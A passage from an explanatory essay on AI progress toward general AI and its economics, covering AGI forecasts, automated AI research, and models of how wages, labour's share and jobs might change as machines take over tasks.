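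OpenAI describes its own progress more cautiously than METR describes Anthropic's. OpenAI's pretraining results improved much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The two companies may differ, or METR's 80% figure may be too high, but neither company has published enough to tell.

People who expect AI to speed up its own improvement would have to reconsider if AI took over a growing share of research but models improved no faster, or if models kept improving rapidly at mathematics and programming but remained poor at choosing research questions. In January 2025 Amodei projected that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by January 2028 at the latest. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

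### Forecasts

People's forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a few fixed tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
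| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates are conditional. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, so their overall median date is later than 2050.

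The stricter definition explains part of the gap between Hassabis and the experts, but probably not 20 years of it. A system that matched people in every cognitive ability would presumably not need decades to overtake the 90th percentile in the last few occupations. Hassabis also has a commercial interest in the technology, while the experts may be slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

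The experts and the Metaculus users also made these forecasts before METR's November report, which surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, Mowshowitz reports. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But this assumes that gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to the rest of research, and METR's own tests that month found models still weak at the judgement such research requires.

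## What economic theory says if computers match people at every task

People could still have paid work even if computers one day do every task at least as well as skilled people. Simon pointed out in 1960 that a partner who is worse at everything can still be worth employing. How much that partner would earn depends largely on how scarce computing power is.

### What an hour of human work would be worth

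Suppose a person writes 10 reports an hour and a machine writes 1,000. An hour of the person's work saves 0.01 hours (36 seconds) of machine time. If the machine's best alternative use earns $100 an hour, an employer will pay the person at most $1 an hour, because the machine could write the same 10 reports at a cost of $1. If machine time is worth $10,000 an hour, the limit is $100 an hour.

Comparative advantage determines which work the person should do. Suppose the machine is 100 times as fast as the person at writing reports but only 10 times as fast at inspecting houses. An hour of the person's work then saves 0.01 machine-hours on reports or 0.1 on inspections. The most an employer would pay for an hour of inspecting is therefore $10 if a machine-hour costs $100, or $1,000 if it costs $10,000, which is ten times the most they would pay for an hour of report writing. The person should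 inspect houses and leave the reports to the machine, even though the machine is faster at both.

People therefore remain worth hiring, but their wages may be too low to live on. A horse could still pull a plough after farmers bought tractors, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. An employer would not want a person even for free if providing a desk and checking the person's work cost more than the machine time saved.

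The argument assumes that computing power is scarce. If machines stand idle, saving machine time is worth almost nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) find that in an economy with more computing power than work for it to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Even when machine time is scarce, its price may not stay high, because a high price encourages firms to build more machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that computing power can earn very high returns at first, but these eventually fall to the ordinary return on capital.

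Better machines do not necessarily lower the limit on pay. If a machine becomes ten times as fast at everything, an hour of human work saves only a tenth as much machine time, but each hour of machine time produces ten times as much on other tasks. These effects cancel out unless prices change. Pay falls if the machine improves most at the tasks people do.

### While some tasks still need a person

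Until computers can do every task, the tasks they cannot do may become more valuable. Suppose a lender needs a credit check and a house inspection for every loan. A machine does 1,000 checks an hour, and an inspector visits two houses an hour. Inspections limit the number of loans, so the lender can make two more loans an hour by adding an inspector but none by adding a machine. The lender will therefore pay more for inspectors, provided enough people want loans and it cannot easily train more inspectors.

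Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study bottlenecks in the quality of work. They build on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's theory multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task can ruin the product. Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task leaves more time for the others.

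In an invented example, a product requires four tasks, and a worker has eight hours. When the worker does a task, its quality equals the number of hours spent on it, and a machine does any task at a quality of 2.

| Tasks done by machine | Worker's hours per remaining task | Value of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 × 2.67³ = 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 2² × 4² = 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 2³ × 8 = 64 |
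| 4 | – | 2⁴ = 16 |

The product can become four times as valuable because the worker concentrates on fewer tasks, even though the machine is no better at any task than the worker was at the start.

The worker's bargaining position weakens when a machine can do the last task. If machines can do only three of the tasks, the firm has no product without the worker, so the worker adds the full 64. Once a machine can do the fourth task at a quality of 2, the firm can make a product worth 16 without the worker, who then adds 48. If machines reach a quality of 8 on all four tasks, they match the best the worker can do by spending all eight hours on a single task. The worker then adds only the value of the machine time saved, as in the reports example.

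Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also argue that forecasts based on the average share of a job's tasks that AI can do will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats their paper as support for the view that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. But the paper's result about income does not carry over to an economy in which no essential task needs a person.

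Partial automation can also reduce the number of jobs. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that whether this happens depends on how the remaining tasks fit together and, as with the insurance clerks, on demand. If lawyers need only a tenth of the time for each case, firms will need fewer lawyers unless clients bring far more cases or the lawyers use the time saved to improve their work on each one.

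### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh examine what happens to wages as machines become able to do nearly every task. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing each requires. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain computing requirement, and that threshold rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does not make up for doing less of another. On any task that machines can do, one unit of machinery does the same work as one person.

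Wages depend on how thinly workers and machines are spread across tasks. Suppose there are 100 workers, 1,000 machines and 100 equally important tasks. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets 20 machines and each of the others gets only two workers, so labour is scarce and wages are high. If machines can do 95 tasks, each of those would get about 10.5 machines and each of the remaining five would get 20 workers. Firms therefore move some workers back to automated tasks, where a worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and competition lowers everyone's wage to that level.

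With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the formulas in the model give these results for ten machines per worker. Output and wages are relative to an economy with no automation:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
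| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of the tasks, then fall by about three-quarters by the time machines can do 90%. Rising wages early in automation therefore do not guarantee that wages will keep rising.

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In the full model, automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, which makes labour scarcer again and raises wages. Korinek and Suh simulate this race under four assumptions about how quickly automation proceeds:

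| Automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, by about 2% a year |
| Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If there are always some tasks that machines cannot do, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the parameters of these simulations, wages grow fastest when the share of these tasks shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, investment cannot keep up with automation and wages collapse. If machines eventually reach every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest, because a worker is then equivalent to one more machine.

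Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, technology improves so quickly that wages can rise again after the collapse. But if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even if some tasks are never automated. When minerals earn 10% of income, wages in the slowest scenario peak after about ten years. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them in one model, so the long-run direction of wages remains unresolved.

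### Higher wages or a collapse?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all work with enough computing power. He assumes computing power is finite at any moment but grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising indefinitely. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. *Supplementary* work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows.

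Restrepo explains why computers would eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task, although comparative advantage might suggest that people should specialise in some and computers in others. If only people did a certain bottleneck task, its output would stay roughly fixed while computers produced more and more of everything else. The economy would then gain by moving some computing power to that task.

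From then on, human work adds to the total supply of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power their work saves, as in the reports example, and do best by choosing the task that saves the most. Supplementary work cannot pay more than it would cost to do by computer, because firms would otherwise automate it.

Since computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If the economy has 10 times the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, workers receive at most 1/11 of all income, or 9%. If it has 1,000 times the computing power needed, they receive at most 0.1%. Their wages need not fall, but nearly all further growth goes to the owners of computers.

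Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's wage collapse. To prove this, he imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce everything the old way and earn what they earned before. If total wages in the AI economy were lower than that, moving would increase output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources as well as it can.

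The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure the change in wages from different starting points. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing power. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, the wage at full automation equals the wage with no automation. The collapse is a fall from the peak in between, when workers benefit from machines that can do most tasks but people are still needed for the rest. Workers in 2026 already benefit from computers in this way, so Restrepo's proof does not guarantee that they would avoid a pay cut.

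The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce, workers in the zone have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. A rise in that total would not help a worker who rents a home and owns no land, and even a rise in total wages does not mean that every worker gains.

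How suddenly workers lose their advantage depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate each task gradually and total wages keep rising. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms with plenty of computing power can adopt a solution as soon as someone finds it. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way take an immediate pay cut.

Average pay may be a poor warning of such changes, because a job usually combines several tasks. If a job has ten essential tasks and machines have a 90% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the others, they can do all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of such jobs, and the other 65% still need a person. If the chance rises to 99%, about 10% of the jobs still need a person, and at 99.9%, about 1% do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can collapse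 through this loss of jobs even if average pay in the remaining jobs does not.

### AI that advises and AI that works alone

The effects also differ between beginners and experts. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, each person can solve a certain share of the problems that arise at work. Less knowledgeable people take on problems and ask experts for help when they get stuck, which takes up the experts' time. A *non-autonomous* AI can only give advice, while an *autonomous* one can also take on problems itself.

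Suppose knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each request for help takes an expert half as long as a worker spends on a problem. The formulas in the model give the following pay, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

| Share of problems the AI can solve | Person | No AI | AI only advises | AI also works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | Can solve none | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
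| 42.5% | Can solve all | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 85% | Can solve none | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 85% | Can solve all | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

An AI that can only advise gives beginners cheap help without competing for their work, but it competes with the experts who used to help them. If the AI can work autonomously, it competes with beginners instead, and experts gain a large supply of cheap workers to supervise. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because some computing power would go unused if AI could only advise.

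The model offers one explanation for why beginners gained most from a language-model assistant that suggested replies to customers, while young people's employment fell in occupations where people commonly had AI do whole tasks. However, experts in the model gain only if they know things that the AI does not. Ide and Talamàs find that an AI able to solve every problem would make the most knowledgeable people worse off.

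### Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation

Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that researchers and firms put too much effort into imitating people and too little into extending what people can do. The trap is that when machines replace workers, the workers lose bargaining power as well as income, and may then be unable to change the policies that left them powerless. If machines instead make workers more useful, the machines' owners still need them, so workers can insist on a share of the gains.

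He also thinks augmentation has more potential than automation. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and free time, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before.

Brynjolfsson blames excessive automation partly on taxes, which in the United States are generally higher on labour than on capital. Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour plus $5 in tax, and an untaxed machine does the same work for $23. The firm will choose the machine, even though it uses more resources than the worker. He adds that researchers like to use human performance as a target, and that managers often find it easier to replace a worker than to redesign the work.

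Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb objected in 2023 that the same tool can augment one worker and replace another. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software removed much of the value of that skill, but it also let many people who lacked the skill earn a living as drivers. A policy against automating navigation would have protected the taxi drivers by keeping many of these other people out of the work.

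Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that makes a similar point about expertise. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people qualify, so employment may rise while pay falls. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a rule protecting jobs by preventing firms from splitting up their tasks can save the senior job while eliminating the junior one.

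The objection is convincing against labelling tools as augmenting or automating without asking whom they affect. It does not apply to Brynjolfsson's point about taxes, since governments could stop favouring machines without classifying them. But equal taxes would not preserve workers' bargaining power once a machine was cheaper and better at every task. A government that wanted firms to use such a machine only as an adviser would have to ban them from letting it work alone, and that ban reduces output in Ide and Talamàs's model.

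### Work that buyers want done by a person

Some customers may want a person to do the work even if a machine could do it equally well. A machine's version would then be a different product, and more computing power would not make it a substitute.

This demand could prevent labour's share of income from falling to zero. Suppose people always spend 10% of their income on live performance, personal care and other services provided by people, and all of this goes to the workers. Labour's share then cannot fall below 10%, and those workers' total pay grows as fast as the economy. Restrepo reaches a different result because he assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and doubts that many patients would insist on a person.

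Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people, such as that of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines can do everything. But the jobs may not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending defendants to a human. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers could not tell whether they were paying for a person.

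An economy loses more when the law reserves work for people than when customers choose to hire them. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government limited automation to make wages grow as quickly as possible. The loss of output would be small at first, but the economy would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced. Customers who pay extra for a human performer, by contrast, get something they value more than the machine's version.

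Chess shows that demand for human work can survive after machines surpass people. People still watch human tournaments nearly 30 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but few players earn a good living from them. To estimate how many people such demand could support, economists could study markets where a machine's version is already as good and much cheaper. They would need to know what share of customers still pay for a person, and whether that share rises as customers become richer.
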